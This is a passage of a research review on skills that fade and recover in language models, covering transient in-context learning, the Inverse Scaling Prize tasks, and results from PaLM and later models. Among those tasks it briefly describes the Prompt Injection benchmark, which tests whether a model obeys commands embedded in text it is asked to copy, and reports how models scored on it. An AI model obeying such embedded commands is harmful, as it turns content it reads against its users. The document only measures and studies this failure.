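The model receives eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth picture to label. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, so the model can find a match and copy its label. But each of the 1,600 characters keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can also memorise the labels and ignore the examples.

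To measure in-context learning separately, Singh and colleagues relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random in each test sequence, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose to a peak and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. An earlier study by Stephanie Chan and colleagues used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so the skill would have seemed permanent from its results.

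Making each layer wider slowed the decline, but adding layers didn't reliably do so. Width might have helped by improving in-context learning itself or by reducing its competition with memorisation. When Singh and colleagues tested these explanations, width brought no consistent benefit on data that only in-context learning could solve, but it helped on data that required memorised labels. They conclude that wider networks probably keep the skill longer because the two strategies compete less, although they used only two seeds per experiment.

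In-context learning declined more slowly when the training data included more characters, or when some characters were much more common than others, as words are in natural language. But an extreme imbalance prevented in-context learning from appearing at all. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline over the range tested. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, and they suggest that the properties of natural language may explain why nobody had reported such a loss in those models.

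### Two strategies that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, analysed a two-layer network to find out what replaces in-context learning. Each input contained two labelled pictures and a third to label. After in-context learning faded, the network used memory to choose between the two labels in the input, regardless of which picture each belonged to. This was a hybrid strategy rather than memory alone, since the network did little better than chance when the correct label was missing.

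Both strategies depend on attention heads, the parts of a network that move information from one position in a sequence to another. During in-context learning, heads in the first layer attach each picture to the label that follows it. Heads in the second layer then find the picture that matches the new one and copy its label. Under the hybrid strategy, the second layer still selects and copies a label, but the first layer no longer attaches pictures to labels. The choice then depends on associations stored in the weights.

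Singh and colleagues tested this by swapping parts between checkpoints of one training run. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, behaviour barely changed, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through, the switch between strategies stopped. Changes in the first layer therefore caused the loss of the skill.

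The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appeared at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when given a finished second layer from an ordinary run. That layer might have helped only because its original network had used in-context learning, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test with second layers from networks trained only on the hybrid strategy. Layers taken partway through that training also sped up learning, but very early or late ones didn't.

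They summarised the interaction in a small mathematical model, with four lists of numbers that training adjusts:

$$L=\Big(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\mu\Big)\,\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\alpha\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

The starred lists are the correct values. The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the next, so a strategy works only when all three of its parts are right. In-context learning needs $a$, the hybrid strategy needs $d$, and both need $b$ and $c$, which stand for the second layer. The list $d$ is eight times as long as $a$ and takes longer to learn. The term with $\alpha$ penalises having $a$ and $d$ at once.

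When the network has learned $a$, $b$ and $c$ perfectly but $d$ is still zero, the loss is $\mu\|d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*\|^2$, which is small but above zero whenever $\mu$ is. Only the hybrid strategy can remove this remaining loss, and the penalty then drives $a$ back to zero. If $\mu$ is zero, in-context learning already brings the loss to zero, and nothing displaces it.

This led Singh and colleagues to predict that in-context learning would last if it were as accurate as its rival. In-context learning was probably less accurate because it had to match two different drawings of the same character, so they made the matching picture in the prompt identical to the new one. In-context learning then persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer network like those in the 2023 experiments, although it had not yet fully faded in the ordinary network they used for comparison. This successful prediction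 about new training data is better evidence for the explanation than a close fit to old curves.

The mathematical model also produced a small dip in the hybrid strategy just as in-context learning formed, and Singh and colleagues then found the same dip in the real network. Competition weakened both strategies, but the hybrid strategy recovered because further training still rewarded it.

### Simple solutions give way to accurate ones

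A similar fade occurs when a model has to infer a formula from examples. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) gave networks sequences of inputs and answers. Each answer was a weighted sum of the input's eight numbers, plus noise. The network had to work out the weights, which stayed the same within a sequence. During training, each sequence's set of weights came from a fixed list.

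A general solution estimates the weights from the examples and works for any set. A specialised solution considers only the sets on the training list and averages them according to how well each fits the examples. The specialised solution is more accurate on the training sequences, but does badly on new weights. Which one a network used, and whether it switched, depended on the length of the list:

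| Sets of weights on the list | Error on new sets during training |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Falls towards that of the general solution, then rises to that of the specialised one |
| 182 or 256 | Falls, then rises part of the way |
| 362 or more | Falls and stays low |

*From Carroll and colleagues. With the shortest lists, networks went straight to the specialised solution.*

Carroll and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In a branch of Bayesian statistics, the cost of a solution after $n$ examples is roughly $n\ell+\lambda\log n$, where $\ell$ is its average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The specialised solution takes over when

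$$n\,(\ell_{\text{general}}-\ell_{\text{special}})>(\lambda_{\text{special}}-\lambda_{\text{general}})\log n$$

If, for example, the specialised solution is more complex by 20 and its loss is lower by 0.01, it becomes favoured after about 20,000 examples. If its loss is only 0.001 lower, as it might be with a longer list, the switch comes after about 250,000. A skill can therefore look stable for a long time while the balance shifts steadily against it.

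Carroll and colleagues treat the formula as a qualitative guide because it comes from Bayesian inference, which is not how networks learn. Their estimates of the complexity of fully trained networks grew with the length of the list, as expected, but levelled off beyond 32 sets. The theory also implies that the general solution should always be replaced eventually, but in their runs with 362 or more sets it never was. They don't know whether those networks lacked capacity, needed longer training or follow a different principle.

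Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, derive the same rise and fall for a learner that can't form competing circuits. Their kernel machine has features fixed in advance, so training only changes how they are combined. It learns simple parts of the answer before complicated ones, starting with the average of the sets of weights on the list. It then learns cubic terms that approximate the general solution, and finally higher-order terms that encode the individual sets. On this account, the general solution is a partly learned version of the specialised one.

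Turnbull and Simon calculated these stages from the data and the features, without fitting them to observed training curves. Their predictions closely matched experiments up to 50,000 training sequences, the most they could test. They also delayed memorisation in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, by making the sets more like draws from a bell curve, without adding any to the list. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also reports fading in networks that never form the matching heads described above. A skill can therefore fade without the competition between circuits that explains the loss in the two-layer network.

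### Room for rare tasks

A rare skill can disappear even when training does reward it, if commoner skills use up the network's capacity. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained networks of different widths on 32 tasks, some much rarer than others. Each task consists of several features, and a network of width $N$ has room for $N$ of them. They proved that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility,

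$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how often task $k$ appears and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much feature $j$ contributes to it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that the features of each contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, all above the 0.05 of the rare task's best feature. A network of width four therefore learns only features of the common task, while a network of width five also learns the rare task's best feature.

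Huang and colleagues found that extra training did not make up for lack of width, as training for up to ten times as long did not lower the loss further. To see why, they withheld a rare task for as many as 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples at once. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next, while wider ones retained enough to build on. Once a wide network has mastered the common tasks, training on them changes its weights only slightly, which preserves the rare skill.

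Huang and colleagues trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted artificial three-token problems into the text, such as comparing two tokens according to a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the rarest problems. Models also learned less well when the same number of problems came in widely spaced batches instead of being spread evenly. The researchers did not test the largest current models or models trained for unusually long.

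### The argument from child development

Someone who expects a language model to recover as children do is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. A general pattern is displacing exceptions.
2. Evidence for the exceptions keeps arriving.
3. The training objective rewards getting the exceptions right.
4. The learner has the capacity for both the pattern and the exceptions.

The conclusion is that the dip will pass. Psychologists' rival accounts of recovery all assume that children go on hearing forms like "went".

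It is easiest to check whether a general pattern is causing the errors when the pattern gives a known wrong answer. Sabatelli saw outputs move towards the sine curve, and Kirov and Cotterell saw that the errors on unfamiliar irregular verbs were all regular forms. If a model's wrong answers don't match the pattern, the comparison with children no longer applies.

None of these experiments removed the exceptions partway through training to see whether recovery failed, so the evidence that recovery depends on continued exposure to them is indirect. Kirov and Cotterell's network got most irregular verbs wrong when they were absent from its training data, and the narrow networks in Huang and colleagues' experiments forgot a rare task between batches.

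The evidence also has to be the right kind. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, studied a different childhood error, saying "Mom laughed the baby" for "Mom made the baby laugh". According to one theory, learners drop the error because they keep hearing the correct alternative. The researchers trained some models on conversations between children and caregivers with the "made … laugh" sentences removed and, for comparison, trained others with an equal number of other uses of "laugh" removed instead.

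The error became less likely without the correct alternative, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The models had apparently learned from verbs such as "boil", which allow both "boil the water" and "make the water boil", that a verb used in one construction is likely to be used in the other. The expected effect appeared only when the researchers removed such sentences for all verbs, and even then it was weak. This is less of a worry for "went" because it appears exactly where "goed" would, so each time a model learns to predict "went", "goed" becomes less likely.

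The premise about reward has the best experimental support. In-context learning faded when the training task favoured a rival strategy and lasted when Singh and colleagues removed the rival's advantage. Training loss kept falling in both cases, so a falling loss can't show that the premise holds for a given skill. A forecaster needs to know whether the answers that count as correct on the test would also lower the loss in training. If the test uses a quotation with a deliberately changed ending, the correct answer usually would not lower it.

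Huang and colleagues' results support a stricter version of the premise about capacity. Their narrow networks could learn each rare task alone but failed when common tasks took up the available capacity, so a forecaster has to consider what else the model is learning. A developer could help a rare skill by adding more examples of it, which raises its utility without enlarging the model.

Even if all four premises are true, recovery depends on training finding the better solution in the time available. Haga and colleagues' models kept encountering correct past tenses, and predicting them lowered the loss, yet the models never got many verbs right. They may have lacked capacity, or training may have ended too soon. The argument can make recovery likely, but it can't establish when recovery will happen.

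### Why model size may give a different curve

Most of these dips and fades occur during training. Whether a curve across model sizes has the same shape depends on how size affects the speed of learning.

Suppose every model's performance dips between 10 and 100 units of progress, and larger models progress faster. After the same amount of training, a small model has reached 5 units, a medium one 50 and a large one 500. Performance plotted against model size is then U-shaped, because only the medium model is in its dip. But if size speeds up learning of the general pattern more than learning of the exceptions, the largest model may be deepest in the dip. Michaelov and Bergen found that Memo Trap scores fell faster in larger models, which fits the second case at least as well as the first.

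It is also risky to assume that a larger network will keep a skill longer, because the effect can depend on whether the added parameters make it wider or deeper. In the 2023 experiments of Singh and colleagues, width slowed the loss of in-context learning, but depth made no consistent difference. Assuming that size doesn't matter is just as risky, since Huang and colleagues' narrow networks never learned rare tasks that wider ones did, however long they trained.

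Small experiments also repeat their data far more than large-model training usually does. Sabatelli's networks trained on every exception 1,200 times. A large language model typically trains on most of its text only once or a few times, so a rare exception may not appear often enough for the same recovery to occur.

### Signs a researcher can measure

The most direct sign is which strategy a model follows when two strategies give different answers. To test this in their two-layer network, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels of the two example pictures. The network gave the swapped label if it used the examples and the original label if it used memory. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the test score moved from one strategy towards the other while the network could still use both, so a researcher might see the shift before the skill was gone. The weight swaps confirmed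 this reading of the score in that network, but nobody has shown that such a test gives early warning in a large language model.

The weight swaps are stronger evidence about causes because researchers change the network and observe the result. However, they require checkpoints from after the skill changed, so they are more useful for explaining a loss than for forecasting one.

Carroll and colleagues measured complexity by changing a network's weights slightly and recording how much the loss rose. The results mostly matched their explanation, but came from networks that had finished training on one artificial task. The researchers also tracked how the networks' outputs changed during training and reduced those changes to two dimensions. One dimension separated the general solution from the specialised one, although the researchers had not specified either solution in advance. This method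 could therefore reveal a change of strategy that no one had thought to test for, but the two dimensions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation.

Huang and colleagues measured interference in the closest setting yet to a realistic language model. At each step, they compared the direction the weights would have to move to improve the rare task with the direction ordinary text was pushing them. A similarity of zero means that ordinary text does not affect the task. The similarity averaged 0.10 in a 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09, and almost exactly zero in a 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02.

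Taken literally, a positive similarity means ordinary text was helping the small model with the rare task. Huang and colleagues instead attribute it to random collisions, because the values swung widely from batch to batch. The size of those swings may be the more useful indicator. They measured only the most affected neurons in one layer, on a task they had inserted themselves. They used the measure to explain differences between models they had already trained, and did not test whether it could predict which skills a model would later lose or recover.

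## Tasks on which larger models got worse and then better

The Inverse Scaling Prize, the contest that produced Memo Trap, collected eleven tasks on which many large models did worse than small ones. Google researchers then ran the same tasks on an even larger model and found that some of the scores that had fallen as models grew had started to rise.

### What the contest asked for

The contest ran from June to October 2022. Entrants submitted a task of at least 300 questions, an argument for why it mattered, and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on it. The organisers, McKenzie and colleagues, offered prizes of $5,000, $20,000 and $100,000. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and gave 11 the smallest prize. No entry won a larger one, in part because many of the tasks did not convincingly show that the failure would matter in real use.

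Entrants could see GPT-3's scores while designing their tasks, so a decline might have been specific to GPT-3. To check for this, the organisers also ran the tasks on DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and an unreleased series from Anthropic, none of which entrants could test. They added GPT-2, OPT and several series that developers had fine-tuned to be more helpful. Training these models took from about $10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. Most of the winning tasks showed a decline in most of the model families. Wrong answer labels would penalise good models, so crowd workers also answered a sample of questions from every task. They agreed with the labels at least 98% of the time.

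These checks make it unlikely that the declines were flukes, but the contest favored tasks on which scores recover late or not at all. A task on which scores had already recovered in the largest of these models would have had little chance of winning. This limits the winners' use as a base rate for other dips.

### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the drop in performance on four of the tasks to a strong prior, where the model follows what it learned in training instead of the prompt. In Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a small mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copy the mistake, while larger ones correct it more often. The other three tasks are Memo Trap, Redefine and Prompt Injection. In Prompt Injection, the model must copy sentences without obeying the commands inside them.

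"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" classifies only Modus Tollens as unwanted imitation, in which a model reproduces human errors from its training text. People often get this inference wrong, so a model that predicts human writing well might get it wrong too. But a slight lean towards "No" would also produce the larger models' low scores.

Four more tasks contain a distractor task, an easier task that a model can mistake for the real one. In Sig Figs, the model must round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, and the options are 94000 and 93786.33. The wrong option is rounded to two decimal places, which is a more familiar operation. NeQA adds "not" to ordinary questions. In Pattern Match Suppression, the model must give a sequence such as A, B, A, B an unexpected ending. In Into the Unknown, the model must choose which of two facts would help explain something, when one of them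 only repeats the prompt.

The last two tasks use solved examples that are correct but misleading. Hindsight Neglect gives ten bets in which the good ones won and the bad ones lost. It then describes a bet that won despite a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. The bet was still a bad decision, but a model that has learned from the examples to judge by results will call it a good one. In Repetitive Algebra, nine examples have the same answer as the final question. The tenth has a different answer, and larger models in some families tend to copy it.

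Of the four causes, McKenzie and colleagues think that distractor tasks and misleading examples are consistent with a later recovery, since a more capable model may work out the intended task. They find strong priors and imitation harder to predict, because further training might teach a model when to rely on the prompt or might strengthen the tendency that causes its errors. They expect performance on Prompt Injection in particular to keep getting worse unless developers train models to tell instructions from other text.

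However, the organisers proposed these causes after seeing the scores, and the boundaries between them are loose. Their announcement of the second-round winners, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, gives Redefine as an example of a distractor task, while their later paper lists it as a strong prior task. A forecaster who relied on the category would have changed their forecast for Redefine without learning anything new about the task.

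### Eleven tasks on a larger model

Training the largest PaLM model took about $2.5\times10^{24}$ operations, 4.5 times as many as any model in the contest. Wei and colleagues ran it and three smaller PaLM models on all eleven tasks, with the organisers' prompts. By their count, scaling became U-shaped on six tasks and remained inverse on four: Redefine, Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression and Prompt Injection. Performance on Repetitive Algebra improved at every size.

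| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | Transient |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | Partial recovery |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | Partial recovery |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | Partial recovery |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Durable to 540B |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Durable to 540B |
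| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | No dip |
| Prompt Injection (loss, lower is better) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Partial recovery |

*The eight tasks not shown earlier, with standard prompts. Scores from Wei and colleagues, in per cent except for the last row; labels follow the definitions used here and ignore rises of less than one point.*

McKenzie and colleagues replied that the larger PaLM models still did worse than small ones on three of the six U-shaped tasks: Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. They mention elsewhere that the same is true of Modus Tollens. The reply is weakest for NeQA, which has only 300 questions. The largest model's gain over the 62-billion-parameter one is probably not sampling noise, since $z$ is about 2.9 even without pairing the two models' answers by question. But the 3.7-point gap between the largest and smallest models has a $z$ of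 only 0.9, so we can't tell from these scores whether the recovery was partial or complete.

Wei and colleagues lead with an average over the ten tasks scored by accuracy. Calculated from their table, this average falls from 52.7% in the smallest model to 36.5% in the next, then ends at 55.9%. Modus Tollens alone accounts for ten of the sixteen points lost. The average ends above its starting point only because it includes Repetitive Algebra, which never dipped. Without that task, it starts at 56.1% and ends at 52.0%.

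The number of U-shaped tasks also changed as Wei and colleagues revised their paper. An early version covered only the four first-round winners and reported that three were U-shaped, but it used altered prompts. Perez, one of the contest's organisers, objected that some of the changes made the tasks easier, for instance by adding a solved example. The next version used the original prompts and reported that two were U-shaped. Perez was satisfied with this test but still found the result somewhat surprising, because the declines had been so consistent in other model families.

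The count then returned to three, because Wei had accidentally swapped the 62-billion-parameter model's scores on NeQA and Hindsight Neglect. With the wrong figure, NeQA's four scores would have been 43.7, 46.3, 44.8 and 40.0, a mild decline with no upturn, so a single error can change how such a short curve is classified.

Readers of the forum where the organisers announced the winners disagreed about how much the PaLM results settled. One considered inverse scaling resolved and thought it was now mainly a warning about extrapolation. Another offered even odds that scale alone would fix NeQA within two years, and about four to one that scale and ordinary fine-tuning would. A more cautious view was that large models might already have the necessary skills but that ordinary prompts didn't bring them out.

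The scores show that a decline across several model families and five orders of magnitude of computation need not continue. But the largest PaLM still scored below 50% on five of the ten accuracy tasks, so a forecaster who expected scale to solve the whole set would have been wrong about half of it at that size.

### How far a better prompt goes

To test whether the models had skills that the prompts didn't bring out, Wei and colleagues first added to the prompts one solved example drawn at random from the same task. The four tasks they had classed as inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat. The largest model also improved on most tasks, but on six of the ten tasks that were now U-shaped or flat, it still did little or no better than the smallest.

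They then wrote one fixed example for each task and tested it with and without an explanation of the answer. The explanation prompts the model to reason step by step before answering.

| Task | Standard prompt | One fixed example | Same example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens | 76.0 | 78.4 | 100.0 |
| Resisting Correction | 82.7 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 88.3 | 86.7 | 97.1 |
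| NeQA | 40.0 | 61.7 | 89.0 |
| Into the Unknown | 36.7 | 47.5 | 83.4 |
| Memo Trap | 40.2 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Redefine | 44.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 90.6 | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 0.1 | 0.2 | 52.2 |
| Sig Figs | 59.9 | 72.8 | 32.5 |

*Accuracy of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model in per cent, from Wei and colleagues.*

Reasoning raised the score on seven tasks, some by a lot, so the low scores on NeQA and Into the Unknown did not reflect a fixed limit of the network. But it lowered the score on Sig Figs by 40 points. The choice of example also mattered on Pattern Match Suppression, where randomly drawn examples raised the score to 24.4%, while the fixed one left it near zero and larger models still did worse.

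The effect of reasoning on the shape of the curves is harder to interpret. With standard prompts, the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options. With reasoning, the model had to write its answer after a set phrase, and only an exact match counted. The smallest model then scored 4.5% on Memo Trap and 0.8% on Resisting Correction, far below the result of guessing between the two options. Wei and colleagues attribute such scores to small models' limited ability to reason this way. A curve can therefore slope upwards partly because the smallest model's score has dropped. They acknowledge that this explains the improving curve on Redefine, where the smallest model fell from 69.3% to 47.8% with reasoning. Reasoning can also produce a new dip. On Pattern Match Suppression, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 87.1%, while the two larger ones reached only 42.0% and 52.2%.

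McKenzie and colleagues gave the Anthropic and DeepMind models up to 72 solved examples. Performance improved on most tasks, but every model they tested this way did worse on Sig Figs with examples than without. On Resisting Correction, scores rose with the first examples and then fell at the two largest numbers of examples.

### How a distractor can produce a U

Wei and colleagues suggest that all eleven tasks contain a distractor task, which leads to wrong answers. In their explanation, a small model can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, so it guesses. A medium model can do only the distractor task, so it answers wrongly, while a large enough model can do the real task. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, tested it on NeQA, which two of them had entered in the contest.

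One NeQA question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". A model that knows what a beagle is but overlooks "not" will choose "dog". Let $q$ be the chance that the model picks the right answer to the plain question, and $n$ the chance that it heeds "not" and reverses its choice. It answers the negated question correctly if it has the plain answer right and reverses it, or has it wrong and doesn't. If the two chances are independent, accuracy is

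$$A=qn+(1-q)(1-n)$$

| $q$ | $n$ | Accuracy | Accuracy if $n$ never passes 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

*Invented figures for four models of increasing size.*

Both skills improve at every step, yet accuracy falls and then rises. The last column shows a family that learns the facts at the same rate but never learns to account for "not", and its accuracy keeps falling. The two families have the same first two scores, so a forecaster with only those scores could not tell them apart.

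The turning point follows from the formula. Writing $q'$ and $n'$ for the rates at which the two chances grow with scale, accuracy changes at the rate

$$A'=n'(2q-1)-q'(1-2n)$$

so it rises when

$$n'(2q-1)>q'(1-2n)$$

The left side is the gain from taking "not" into account more often, which is large only if the model usually knows the plain answer. The right side is the loss from knowing more plain answers while still overlooking "not". Between the first two models in the table, with $q$ and $n$ taken halfway through the step, the gain is 0.01 and the loss is 0.19. Between the second and third, the gain is 0.125 and the loss is 0.065, so accuracy rises. Once $n$ passes one half, the right side is no longer positive, and improving either skill raises accuracy. A model that usually knows the plain answers scores above chance only when $n$ is above one half, so accuracy can start to rise well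 before it exceeds chance.

Zhang and colleagues measured the two skills separately. They estimated $n$ from how accurately a model could tell a negated question from a plain one, treating 50% as $n=0$ and 100% as $n=1$. Their results for one series of OpenAI models allow a check of the formula:

| Model | Plain questions right | Negation recognised | Accuracy by the formula | Measured accuracy |
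|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Davinci | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Davinci, version 2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Davinci, version 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

*The fourth column is calculated; the others are from Zhang and colleagues.*

The formula gets the direction right at every step but overestimates both the fall and the recovery. Zhang and colleagues present it as an explanation of the shapes, not a way to predict exact scores. Recognising a negation may be easier than acting on it, which would explain why the later models did worse than the formula implies. The upturn also coincides with new versions of one model, so it may be due more to changes in training than to scale. The researchers used only 100 questions, chosen from those whose plain versions larger models answered better. This selection made the fall easier to see, but it also produced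 part of the rise in $q$.

The shape of the curve also depended on the prompt. With a plain prompt, the four original GPT-3 models scored 54%, 54%, 36% and 33%. With a hint added, they scored 55%, 47%, 35% and 51%, and with worked examples that included reasoning, they scored 48%, 48%, 53% and 65%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is one underlying U-shaped curve, with weaker models or prompts on its left side and stronger ones on its right. This explanation fits the results, but it would fit almost any curve unless a researcher could predict where the turn should come.

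Measuring the second skill separately gives only limited warning of an improvement. In the table, recognition of negation was at chance in both Curie and Davinci, then jumped to 95% in the next version. But when the prompt included a hint, Davinci already recognised 94% of negations, one version before models could do this with the plain prompt. This is a single case, but it suggests testing a declining skill with the strongest available prompt and considering whether later models might do as well with ordinary prompts.

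The training data can also move the turning point. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of different sizes on film reviews followed by a statement such as "This does not suggest it is good", varying the share of statements that contained "not". After one pass through the data, performance on negated statements fell with model size when 0.01% of the examples were negated, followed a U-shaped curve at 0.1%, and rose steadily at 1%. Two more passes turned the falling curve at 0.01% into a U and the U at 0.1% into a steady rise. Because this experiment varied the training data directly, it is stronger evidence for the distractor account than the comparison of released models. It also agrees with the small-network result that rare skills need either more examples or a larger model.

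Elsewhere the distractor account has a mixed record. Of the four tasks the organisers put in this group, Sig Figs recovered fully on PaLM, and NeQA recovered at least partly, but Into the Unknown and Pattern Match Suppression did not recover. The account explains how a recovery can happen, but whether it will happen depends on how much models improve at a skill that the falling score barely reflects.

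### The same tasks during training

Michaelov and Bergen tested the Pythia models during training on ten of the prize tasks, all but Prompt Injection, and on two versions of TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. On five of the twelve tests (Memo Trap, Hindsight Neglect, Pattern Match Suppression and both versions of TruthfulQA), scores fell as training went on and fell faster in larger models. On Redefine, Repetitive Algebra and Resisting Correction, only the largest one or two models showed signs of a decline.

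Resisting Correction is the most difficult of these tasks to forecast. Across the Pythia family, scores improved with both model size and training, and the 12-billion-parameter model was among the best at the task until its score dropped late in training. Neither the smaller models' scores nor its own earlier scores would have given a forecaster reason to expect the drop.

The statistics probably overstate how certain the trends are. Michaelov and Bergen fitted a regression to 64 scores per task as if they were independent, but eight snapshots of one model share most of their training. This is unlikely to matter much for the clearest results, such as those for Memo Trap and TruthfulQA.

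Pythia provides little evidence about recovery because its models seem to cover only the downward side of these curves. The largest one took about $2.2\times10^{22}$ operations to train, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. PaLM's 8-billion-parameter model took $3.7\times10^{22}$, and every upturn on PaLM came at a larger size than that model. Comparisons of computation between model families are rough, however.

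McKenzie and colleagues followed larger models from Anthropic, with up to 52 billion parameters, through training on more tokens, up to 400 billion. Scores on Hindsight Neglect, NeQA and Pattern Match Suppression fell during training at every model size. On Pattern Match Suppression, most of the fall came at around one billion tokens in all but the smallest model. On Sig Figs and Into the Unknown, only the larger models declined, which may be why the smaller Pythia family showed no clear trend on either. On Redefine, Repetitive Algebra and Prompt Injection, large models improved for a while and then got worse, as on Memo Trap.

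### The record on TruthfulQA

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published the TruthfulQA test and found that larger models gave fewer correct answers than smaller ones. One question is about what to take for a viral infection. The true answer is rest and fluids, and one false answer is antibiotics. McKenzie and colleagues class this pattern as unwanted imitation, because a model that predicts internet text well will also predict the misconceptions in it.

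Later results on TruthfulQA are mixed. Of Michaelov and Bergen's twelve tests, the version of TruthfulQA that compares the total probability of true and false answers showed the clearest decline. But Wei and colleagues list TruthfulQA among the earlier examples of U-shaped scaling, citing results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Amin's proposed critical size could reconcile the two findings, but it needs stronger evidence.

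McKenzie and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning on human feedback reversed the decline on misconceptions. This fine-tuning rewards true answers directly, while training on more internet text may keep rewarding the misconceptions. A forecaster who expects the next model to be more truthful should therefore say whether the reason is its size or its fine-tuning.

### The tasks on models from 2025

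All the good results on the prize tasks since PaLM are ambiguous in the same way. GPT-4 did well on Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra. On Hindsight Neglect, scores fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% in GPT-4. OpenAI reported this as a reversal of the trend, but as with GPT-4's score on Modus Tollens, scale may not have been the cause.

In 2025, Gema and colleagues re-ran nine of the eleven tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, omitting Sig Figs and Prompt Injection. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens however long they reasoned, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. With more reasoning, all three improved on Resisting Correction, and Claude Sonnet 4 also improved on Redefine and Pattern Match Suppression. Longer reasoning made no difference to any model on NeQA or Into the Unknown.

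These scores show that language models can do several tasks on which many of the large models in the contest did badly. The 98% score on Modus Tollens is weaker evidence than it looks, because every correct answer is still "Yes". Reasoning before answering can't fully explain that score, because Claude Sonnet 4 did just as well with reasoning switched off.

However, the re-run cannot show that scale was responsible. Gema and colleagues plotted performance against thinking time, not model size as in the contest. Their three models had also received extensive further training to follow instructions and solve problems, unlike the plain language models in the contest. This training is directly relevant to tasks that models usually fail by ignoring an instruction, though it doesn't always help. McKenzie and colleagues found that performance on Resisting Correction declined more steeply in two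 model series fine-tuned on human feedback or ratings. The contest organisers had also put the winning questions online, so later models may have been trained on them. To isolate the effect of scale, a researcher would need to test several sizes of one recent model family before fine-tuning, using the original prompts and newly written questions.

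## Declines that have not reversed with scale

Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize designed their tasks to make large models fail. Researchers have since found declines on more ordinary tasks, such as forecasting an epidemic, interpreting a photograph or answering a school science question. Changing the prompt removes some of these declines, but no remedy tried so far has removed the others.

### Forecasts of growth that breaks

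In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models to forecast quantities that grow fast and may then collapse. Their main test used simulated games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete for land and money. The researchers stopped each game partway, gave the model a written report on the state of play, and asked it to forecast later values, such as the size of a civilisation's treasury. The games were new, so the models can't have seen the outcomes in training.

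The model answers with five percentiles instead of a single number. Its 90th percentile, for example, should be a value that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. The researchers score the whole forecast with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $y$ is the outcome and $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$. The term $\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]$ is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

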